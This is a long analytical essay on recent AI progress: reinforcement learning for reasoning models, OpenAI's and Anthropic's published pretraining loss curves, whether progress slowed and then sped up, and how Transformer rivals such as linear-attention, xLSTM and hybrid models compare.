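Developers still need a large supply of tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe how a project called SWE-rebench makes programming tasks from past work on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The project started with 450,000 proposed changes to existing software and ended up with 21,336 tasks. A change qualified only if at least one automatic test failed before it, every failing test passed after it, and no test that had passed before broke. DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

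Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can check the result. For work in law or finance, companies often hire professionals to write tasks and grading instructions.

### Why longer reasoning helps

A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps before it has to produce the next token. Writing down intermediate results removes much of this limit, because each new token involves another pass through the network that can use everything written so far. This probably explains why the reasoning model did so much better in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues.

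Reinforcement learning helps models use this extra room. If checking a calculation or trying a second method leads to more correct answers, training makes the model do so more often. Developers don't have to specify these behaviors in advance.

The extra tokens cost money every time someone uses the model. In Epoch AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on "extended thinking" multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. A company that measures only training compute would miss most of this cost.

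### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Pretraining loss describes the base model, so two products with the same loss but different abilities must owe the difference to something that happened later. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, uses such cases to argue that loss alone is an inadequate measure of progress. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) was a response to the loss record that OpenAI had published a month earlier. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures, with scores on Anthropic's own capability index:

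| Model | Approximate pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The first four models come from OpenAI. The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5, which relied on better pretraining, had a clearly lower loss but scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

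These comparisons come close to a natural experiment. Kourabi and Patel say that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the GPT-4o base model, and that post-training alone therefore produced OpenAI's gains for 18 months. The equal losses are consistent with this for o1 and o3. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking switched off, as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that it was also built on its predecessor's base model.

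The table doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning from other changes after pretraining, since the later models also had better instruction data and wrote longer answers. OpenAI measured its losses on a sample of its own code, so two base models with equal losses might still differ in other subjects. But such differences can't easily explain a gap of 22 points, especially when a considerably better base model added only 10.

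The step from o1 to o3 also brought a smaller gain than the step from GPT-4o to o1. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, according to Khatri and colleagues. The gain was 6.5 points, compared with 15.5 for the earlier step, but two steps are too few to establish a trend.

### What was reasoning worth in compute?

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg expressed the gain from reasoning training as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimate was about 9 times the pretraining compute of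 GPT-4o.

For other tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more compute to train than their counterparts. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to the longer answers.

They consider these numbers very uncertain. They had few models to work with, some of the pairs are guesses, and o3 may have started from a later base model than GPT-4o. Their curve also includes ordinary improvements in pretraining methods, which could make the gain from reasoning look smaller than it was.

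The gain was broad but uneven. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks, and rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning helped a lot with competition mathematics but hardly at all with creative writing or with guessing a photo's location. Ho and Berg suspect that performance improves most on tasks whose answers a program can check, though they found exceptions.

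Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning may have been a bigger step than the Transformer or mixture of experts, at least on the benchmarks they used. That is plausible if the Transformer was worth a factor of 7.2, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, but much less so if its advantage had grown to a factor of 352 by 2023, as Gundlach and colleagues calculated. The comparison is also inexact because the reasoning figure is based on benchmark scores and the Transformer figures are based on loss. A factor of 10 would put reasoning in the same range as the more recent estimates for mixture of experts.

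### Did progress speed up when reasoning models arrived?

If reasoning was such a large step, overall progress should have sped up. Epoch AI calculates that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. That date is about five months before OpenAI released o1, so reasoning models can't explain the start of the speedup. However, the index has few data points around that time, and a fitted turning point can easily be off by some months.

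Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the idea more carefully. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. To see which curve predicted best, they repeatedly fitted each one to only the earlier results and compared its forecast with the actual results from the next six months.

The capabilities index, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of acceleration. For all three, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to models without reasoning and another to reasoning models. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast, which means that reasoning models brought a one-time jump and also kept improving faster.

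The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at these tasks and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The comparison also had only about a year of earlier data. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, so progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

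The test can't show which change was responsible, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer answers and more compute per answer within the same few months. The blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that the 2024 acceleration occurred in OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. The same training methods may have reached full scale later at Anthropic, although AI's growing help with research could also explain the second acceleration.

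Some of the speed-up may have been temporary. Reinforcement learning started as a very small share of total training compute, so companies could increase it much faster than the total. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) that tenfold increases every few months would use up the available training compute within about a year, after which growth would have to slow to the overall rate of about fourfold a year. Some companies started later or moved more slowly. According to Kourabi and Patel, Alibaba's Qwen team was still using only about 5 percent as much compute for post-training as for pretraining in early 2026.

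### Do the gains from reinforcement learning level off?

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying this question. They measured the share of unseen mathematics problems a model solves, and found that it follows an S-curve as compute for reinforcement learning grows:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the model's starting score. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Their recommended method had a B of about 2, which gives the following shares:

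| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 10 | 99% |

Returns diminish much faster here than under the power law of pretraining, because a tenfold increase in compute beyond the midpoint achieves nearly all the available gain. In the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the scores over the next 50,000 followed it closely.

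However, the curve applies to one combination of model, method and problems, and changing any of these moves the ceiling. In one comparison, computing the final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the variation of about 0.02 between runs. Longer reasoning and larger batches of problems also raised it. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling than the standard model with 8 billion parameters, and outperformed it with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning.

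Later studies haven't settled where the ceiling lies for better models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line that rises with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. The two fitted about equally well over the first 200 training steps. By step 350, a model trained only on mathematics had stayed closer to the straight line, but one trained on mathematics and programming had levelled off.

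An S-curve looks almost straight in its middle section, so a short run can't show how high the curve will go. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) couldn't determine the ceiling with the compute available, so it covers only the part of the curve before it flattens.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size also grows with the compute available for reinforcement learning. A developer who keeps training the same small model will reach diminishing returns sooner than one who moves to a larger model. The published curves therefore show that a single training run levels off, but not that reinforcement learning as a whole is about to level off.

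### New abilities or better use of old ones?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model choose the best solutions it can already produce more often, the gains must end once it always chooses them. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is its success rate with one attempt, and Pass@1024 is the share of problems it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. Better choices should raise Pass@1, while Pass@1024 roughly indicates how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

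Cheng and colleagues most often found that Pass@1 rose while Pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. The trained models were more reliable, but the base model solved some problems that they never did. But on BoxNet, a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded, Pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and Pass@1024 rose from 34 to 51 percent.

The researchers then compared how one base model and its trained version answered 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each model. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

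Those methods weren't necessarily new to the model. A method that a base model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can by itself produce both the rises and the falls in Pass@1024. Their training runs were short, though, and they cite other work in which longer training widened the range of problems a model could solve.

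Even if training only helps a model choose a better method, the practical gain can be very large, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

### A second breakthrough or a further use of the first?

Reinforcement learning doesn't alter the Transformer's central operation, so by the structural test it isn't a foundational change to the architecture. It isn't a refinement of the architecture either, because the training steps would work with any network that assigns probabilities to tokens, including an LSTM. Learning from rewards is also much older than the Transformer, but applying it on a large scale to language models that reason in writing was new.

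The main argument for calling reinforcement learning a further use of the Transformer is that it depends heavily on the base model. A model learns nothing from problems it never solves, and a larger base model raises the limit on what it can achieve through training. Pretraining a Transformer on enormous amounts of text made models good enough for reinforcement learning to work. On this view, the gains since 2024 are a delayed benefit of that pretraining.

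The equal-loss comparisons favour the view that these gains came from training methods rather than the architecture. OpenAI gained more by changing the later training of the GPT-4o base model than it did from the better base model of GPT-4.5. Matching those gains through pretraining alone might have taken around ten times the compute. Crediting them to the 2017 design would mean crediting the Transformer for almost anything that anyone does with it.

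Reinforcement learning seems best described as a second major advance, one that needed the Transformer and makes it more valuable. This weakens the claim that everything since 2017 has been minor refinement, but it doesn't show that the architecture kept improving. Gains from longer reasoning are harder to credit to either reinforcement learning or the architecture. Roughly half of Ho and Berg's estimated gain came from longer answers, which depend on attention over long texts and on the smaller caches that engineers have built into the Transformer since 2017.

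## Did progress slow in 2024 and 2025, and why did it speed up in 2026?

AI models kept improving through 2024 and 2025, but at OpenAI very little of the improvement came from pretraining. Apart from one expensive exception, the loss of the company's base models hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, then fell steeply in 2026. The people who said in late 2024 that pretraining had stalled were describing a real stall, but it was temporary.

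### The case for a slowdown

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on OpenAI's next flagship model, code-named Orion. Employees who had tested it found that it improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and some thought it wasn't reliably better at coding. Days later Bloomberg reported that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes, that a new version of Google's Gemini was disappointing its developers, and that Anthropic was behind schedule with its largest model.

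These reports relied on unnamed employees. They are decent evidence that several expensive training runs disappointed their developers, but not that the scaling laws had failed. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at nearly 70 times GPT-3's. A later model with a smaller increase in compute could have improved exactly as much as the scaling laws predicted and still have disappointed anyone who expected another improvement as large as GPT-4's.

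Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company that spring, told Reuters the same month that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In December he told NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that pretraining as we know it would "unquestionably end". He argued that chips and algorithms keep improving, but there is only one internet to train on. He was forecasting a limit on the supply of text and gave no measurements of how close that limit was. He had also just founded a company to pursue other approaches.

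Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It solved 37 percent of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o and 87 percent for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers after less than five months. GPT-4.5 had clearly improved on GPT-4o, which is the fairer comparison for judging pretraining, but many users concluded that making models larger would lead to no further progress. The result for o3-mini shows that reinforcement learning was a much cheaper way to get better at mathematics at the time.

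### OpenAI's loss record

Outsiders got actual numbers two years after the first press reports, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). It gives the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI had held out of training. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article on the German news site KIberblick, lists several of the values. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, describes some of the models in between.

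| Model | Release | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 |
| A newer model | 2026 | about 0.76 |

A loss of 0.90 corresponds to guessing among 2.46 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 to guessing among 2.14. According to KIberblick, Pachocki wrote that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread.

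Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They note that the fall should slow down under standard scaling laws.

The factor of seven is uncertain. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten and adds that measures of capability didn't speed up by nearly as much. The second line covers only nine months and a few models. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

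A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could distort the flat part of the curve. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses don't correct for it. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, each token would carry more information and be harder to predict. A loss of 0.904 per new token would then equal 0.859 per old token, and a real improvement over GPT-4 would be almost invisible on the curve.

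### The flat stretch makes the later fall look steeper

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 most likely share one base model. While a company reuses a base model, its pretraining loss stays the same, regardless of how much further pretraining would have lowered it.

Including GPT-4.5 also makes the speedup look much smaller. If we count only base models that beat every earlier one, the loss fell by about 0.114 in the 27 months from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, or 0.05 a year. It fell by another 0.116 in the roughly 21 months from GPT-4.5 to the model at 0.76, or 0.07 a year. By this measure, progress sped up by roughly a third instead of sevenfold. Averages between so few points are crude, and nearly all of the second fall came in 2026. Still, much of the contrast between the two lines comes from the long period in which OpenAI released no base model that was both better and cheap enough to keep.

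The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that METR's default explanation should have been that OpenAI solved its training problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and used spare compute for a few larger runs in quick succession. Many people in the industry knew that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for another large run of three to four months.

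This explanation fits the dates well. If it is right, the steep fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up its stored improvements, so the losses of its 2027 models will be a fairly good test of it.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models since Claude 1 in 2023. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, describes the last three points on the curve as unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Loss dropped sharply with the November model, which also scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, on capability.

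Anthropic's curve is also flat from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. So at both companies, pretraining loss did not change across several releases around the time of the press reports.

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the heights of the two curves can't be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. If half the tokens in one company's sample belong to standard phrases that every model predicts perfectly, each model's average loss is half what it would be on the other tokens alone, and so is the fall per year. A fall of 0.156 a year on OpenAI's code could therefore correspond to 0.08 or 0.3 on Anthropic's.

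This change of units doesn't change a curve's shape. If one part of a curve is seven times as steep as another, halving all the losses leaves the ratio at seven. We can therefore compare when and how sharply the curves bend, but we can't tell which company has the better base model.

### Could more compute alone explain the fall?

Suppose OpenAI had kept its methods fixed after GPT-4o and only added compute. Under the power law for reducible loss, with floor E and scaling exponent γ, going from a loss of L₁ to L₂ multiplies the compute by

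C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/γ)

If the loss has a floor of 0.5, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 cuts the reducible loss from 0.40 to 0.26, a factor of 1.54. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, this takes 1.54^(1/0.093), or about 100 times the compute. With the exponent of 0.178 from the corrected Chinchilla data, it takes 11 times. The compute estimate depends even more on the assumed floor.

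| Assumed floor | Compute needed, exponent 0.093 | Compute needed, exponent 0.178 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6× | 2.6× |
| 0.3 | 17× | 4.4× |
| 0.5 | 100× | 11× |
| 0.6 | 860× | 34× |
| 0.65 | 6,800× | 100× |

Nobody knows the loss floor for OpenAI's code. Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.7, so he presumably thinks the floor is below that range. The exponents come from general text and may differ for code.

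At the usual growth of 4.5-fold a year, training compute rises by a factor of 3 over the nine months after METR's break and by about 43 over the two and a half years since GPT-4o. A factor of 3 would be enough only in the table's most favourable cases, while a factor of 43 would be enough in about half of them all. More compute alone is therefore a plausible explanation only if OpenAI made up for two years of missed growth at once.

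Two pieces of evidence suggest that the less favourable values are closer to the truth. The first comes from the AI company Magic, which trained models at four levels of compute with one recipe and measured their loss on private code. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives these results, in bits per byte:

| Training compute | Loss on private code |
|---|---|
| about 10²¹ | 0.246 |
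| 1.1 × 10²² | 0.222 |
| 1.6 × 10²³ | 0.202 |
| 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.194 |

OpenAI's loss fell by 16 percent. Starting from Magic's smallest model, the same drop takes roughly 70 times the compute. Starting from the second-smallest, it takes more than 145 times, because the largest model used 145 times the compute and its loss was only 13 percent lower. Percentages don't depend on the units of loss, so we don't need to know OpenAI's tokenizer to compare them. However, loss may be easier or harder to reduce on OpenAI's code than on Magic's.

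The other check is GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, according to an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. Its loss was 0.034 lower. If each tenfold increase lowers the loss by that much, a fall of 0.14 would take over 10,000 times the compute. The true requirement could be much lower, because the change of tokenizer may have hidden some of GPT-4.5's improvement and the run may have gone badly. But compute alone could account for the fall only if the requirement were several hundred times lower.

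There is also no sign that the industry suddenly had far more compute. Davidson (2026) states in *Updates from METR report* that growth in research labour has accelerated but growth in compute hasn't. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵, so three years later Anthropic was training many of its models with less than five times as much compute. OpenAI may have used more, but compute was probably not the main cause of the speed-up at either company.

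### Better algorithms

Better methods are the obvious alternative explanation. Magic estimates that its current recipe matches DeepSeek-V4's larger base model on private code with 48 times less training compute. Between late 2024 and September 2026, its recipe became about 500 times more efficient. Some of this gain was catching up, since its initial recipe was 5.6 times less efficient than DeepSeek's, but the rest would still be more than enough to explain a fall like OpenAI's.

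Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes to architecture, training algorithm, training objective and data selection, whose effects multiplied. It tests each change by training three models across a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps the change if the fitted power law suggests it will help at scale. Many changes that improved tiny models didn't improve large ones. The gain looks much more like the result of a long series of modest improvements than of a single invention, though one company's experience may not be typical.

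If OpenAI found a similar set of improvements over two years but didn't use them in a new base model until 2026, its models' loss would have dropped suddenly even though research had advanced steadily. A model's release date is therefore weak evidence of when its developers had the ideas behind it.

### Training data closer to the test

Because OpenAI tests its models on code, adding more code to the training text could lower the loss without making the models better at anything else. Toby Ord has raised this suspicion, which is reasonable because developers have emphasized coding more in recent years. Radar Digital also notes that the two companies measured pretraining on different datasets.

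Magic's results show how much measured efficiency can depend on the choice of text. Compared with DeepSeek-V4's larger model, Magic's recipe looks 21 times as efficient on mathematics papers and 127 times as efficient on worked solutions to mathematics problems. A company that published only the second figure would make its progress look much greater.

The best evidence against the suspicion comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a mix of other material, all more recent than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, so models that predicted code well generally predicted the other text well too. More code in training therefore can't easily explain most of the differences among the models.

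OpenAI's models weren't in this sample, and OpenAI could have trained on a larger share of code than others did. This probably had a mild effect, but it would have to be very large to account for a fall of 0.14. The new models' results in mathematics also suggest that they improved at more than predicting code.

### Larger models that companies can afford to run

OpenAI could train GPT-4.5 but couldn't sell it at a price that many users would pay. Developers in this position train smaller models than the Chinchilla rule recommends. When faster chips make large models cheaper to run, developers can train models closer to the recommended size.

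The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The same training compute could have trained a model that uses about 300 billion parameters per token on a sixth as much text. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, this would have lowered the reducible loss by 18 percent, as much as tripling the compute would. The estimate is rough because the formula describes dense models and DeepSeek-V4 is a mixture of experts.

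Users seem willing to pay for larger models again. Anthropic charged about five times as much for its Mythos model as for its previous top model, which suggests Mythos is considerably bigger. A threefold gain would contribute to the fall in loss, but it would be far too small to explain it alone.

### Research done by AI

The most consequential explanation would be that AI systems now do much of the research. METR used internal data to examine this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that research done by AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found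 most informative.

The timing of the fall in OpenAI's loss counts against AI as its cause. The fall began with models released in February and March 2026, and OpenAI must have settled much of their design in 2025, when AI agents were far less capable. According to KIberblick, Pachocki thinks that AI could bring a rush of advances in AI research from 2027, similar to the one in mathematics. He would hardly place that rush in the future if he thought AI had already caused the fall of early 2026. AI could well have contributed more to the models of autumn 2026, and it would become the leading explanation if the loss keeps falling this fast after the stored-up improvements have been used.

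Progress most likely sped up in 2026 because two years of improved methods reached OpenAI's products at about the same time, and because more compute and larger models added to their effect.

### Task length as a second measure

METR's time horizon doesn't depend on loss. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) updated its estimates and again found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent doubling time of 3.6 months, and time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. At that pace, task length grows tenfold each year.

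This trend doesn't show a slowdown in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI found that time horizons had already sped up with the first reasoning models, while OpenAI's loss was flat. So AI progress as a whole hadn't stalled, despite the reports about pretraining.

Reinforcement learning also helps explain why progress on the loss seems to have sped up so much more than progress on capability. The time horizon now grows about twice as fast as before, measured in doublings per year, while the loss improves seven times as fast. During the flat years, reinforcement learning kept lengthening the tasks that models could complete, while the loss of the base models didn't improve. The time horizon was therefore already growing faster, which makes its later speedup smaller by comparison.

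Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in February that the time horizons followed an S-curve that had already passed its steepest point. The data available then couldn't rule this out, but the faster doubling that METR reported in November makes it much less plausible.

The measurements have become much noisier, though. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model could complete nearly all the tasks in the set. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the human times for the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. The direction of the change is fairly secure, but the data are too uncertain to justify a doubling time as precise as 3.6 months.

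### Did the architecture change?

The loss records and time horizons can't show whether the gains came from the Transformer. A new architecture, better text and more compute all lower the loss, and a model's score on a long programming task doesn't show which of them raised it. OpenAI could have replaced attention in GPT-6.2 or kept it in every layer, and either would fit the published curve. The same is true of Anthropic's unreleased models.

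The open-weight models of 2026 all still use attention in at least some layers, and Magic's efficiency gains came from many changes at once, so a series of refinements more likely explains the fall in loss. But Magic doesn't disclose which architectural changes it made or how much each one contributed, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclose even less.

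## Could another architecture do better, and why has none taken over?

You can't tell from the loss records which architecture produced them, but researchers have also compared the Transformer directly with its rivals. At equal compute, several rivals now match it or do slightly better, though nobody has convincingly shown that any of them gains more from scale than the Transformer does. The most successful are hybrids, which keep attention in some layers and replace it in the rest. Some of the best open-weight models are already hybrids, so a partial takeover may be under way.

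### The starting point in 2022

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google compared ten designs by training over 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They fitted a line to each design's pretraining performance against compute. A steeper slope means the design gains more from extra compute.

| Design | Main change from the Transformer | Slope |
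|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.54 |
| Universal Transformer | Reuses the same layer repeatedly | 0.50 |
| Evolved Transformer | Adds convolutions, found by automated search | 0.44 |
| Lightweight convolutions | Combine only nearby tokens | 0.32 |
| Performer | Linear attention | 0.25 |
| Switch Transformer | Mixture of experts | 0.23 |

In tests by Tay and colleagues, the plain Transformer improved fastest as models grew, although other designs beat it at some sizes. Going from the "base" to the "large" size lowered its loss by 8.4 percent and the Performer's by only 2.7 percent. Tay and colleagues advised caution about spending heavily on designs that drastically change attention.

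The Switch Transformer's low slope shows how misleading such a test can be. Its mixture-of-experts design is now standard in leading open-weight models, and later studies found that the design's advantage grows with compute. Tay and colleagues had warned that they had scaled their largest Switch model badly. They also trained every model for the same number of steps, so larger models were trained on no more text than smaller ones.

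### Linear attention and state-space models

Linear attention drops the softmax to avoid a cost that grows with the square of the text's length. The output for a query q is then the sum of (kᵢ · q)vᵢ over all earlier tokens, where kᵢ and vᵢ are their keys and values. The model can collect everything it needs for this sum in one matrix S as it reads:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

yₜ = Sₜqₜ

Each new token takes the same amount of work, however long the text is. This makes the layer a recurrent network, like an LSTM but with a matrix as its memory. *State-space models* such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state forward, and the current token determines how much of it they keep.

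Simply adding new entries causes trouble when information changes. Suppose a text gives a shop's opening time as 9 and later corrects it to 10, and the model stores both numbers under the same key of length 1. A matching query then returns 19. DeltaNet, a newer design, first looks up the old value and adds only the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

With β = 1, the model finds 9, adds 1 and later returns 10. Gated DeltaNet also lets old entries fade, at one rate per attention head. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a separate rate for each row of the matrix, so the model can forget more selectively. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 in tests with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters.

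Unlike those of the original LSTM, these updates are linear in the old state, so during training a program can process a whole chunk of tokens in parallel with matrix multiplications.

### Pure recurrent models learn well but forget details

In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, including LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, made the largest comparison of a pure recurrent design with the Transformer. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10²² operations. xLSTM, a modernised LSTM with a matrix memory, reached a lower loss than a dense Transformer at every compute budget.

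xLSTM's advantage seems to come from using less compute to combine information across tokens, so the same total compute can train a larger model. Models of the same size had nearly the same loss in either design when each used its compute as well as possible. The reduction in compute grows with the length of the training texts, which was 8,192 tokens in the main experiments. The researchers didn't test how well the models recall details from long texts, where a fixed-size memory should do worst.

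Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes a memory of 128 by 128 numbers per attention head. Such a matrix can keep at most 128 keys completely separate, so in a text of a million tokens, new entries blur or displace old ones.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by giving models short programs that set a list of bits, then asking for the value of one of them. A pure Gated DeltaNet model answered correctly 83 percent of the time with 64 bits and 68 percent with 128. Guessing would get 50 percent, and a Transformer was almost perfect.

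The Transformer did badly at a different task, in which the model had to follow a long series of changes to a stored state, like tracking which cup hides a ball as the cups are shuffled. The recurrent model remained almost perfect. The Transformer's fixed number of layers explains the difference. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, the Transformer can't carry out an arbitrarily long series of such updates without writing out intermediate steps.

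### Hybrids keep some attention

A hybrid uses mostly recurrent layers, with a few attention layers to look up exact details. Merrill and colleagues ran the best controlled test of this idea. They took Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter Transformer, and replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers. They trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, using nearly the same recipe as the original.

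The hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49 percent fewer training tokens and its loss on web text with 35 percent fewer. Those savings correspond to compute-equivalent gains of about 2x and 1.5x. After pretraining, the hybrid was better than Olmo 3 at mathematics but worse at programming, where it scored 17.1 compared with 19.6. It caught up on programming in the next training stage, although the two models' training recipes differed slightly in that stage.

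It also did better on RULER, a standard test of long texts, except at the shortest length:

| Text length in tokens | Olmo 3 | Hybrid, same extension method | Hybrid, rotary position code removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

However, the attention layers that the researchers replaced could see only the latest 4,096 tokens. A Transformer with full attention in every layer might have done better on long texts, but it would have needed much more memory. For a text of 32,000 tokens, a full attention layer with shared keys and values stores about 128 megabytes, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 megabyte at any length.

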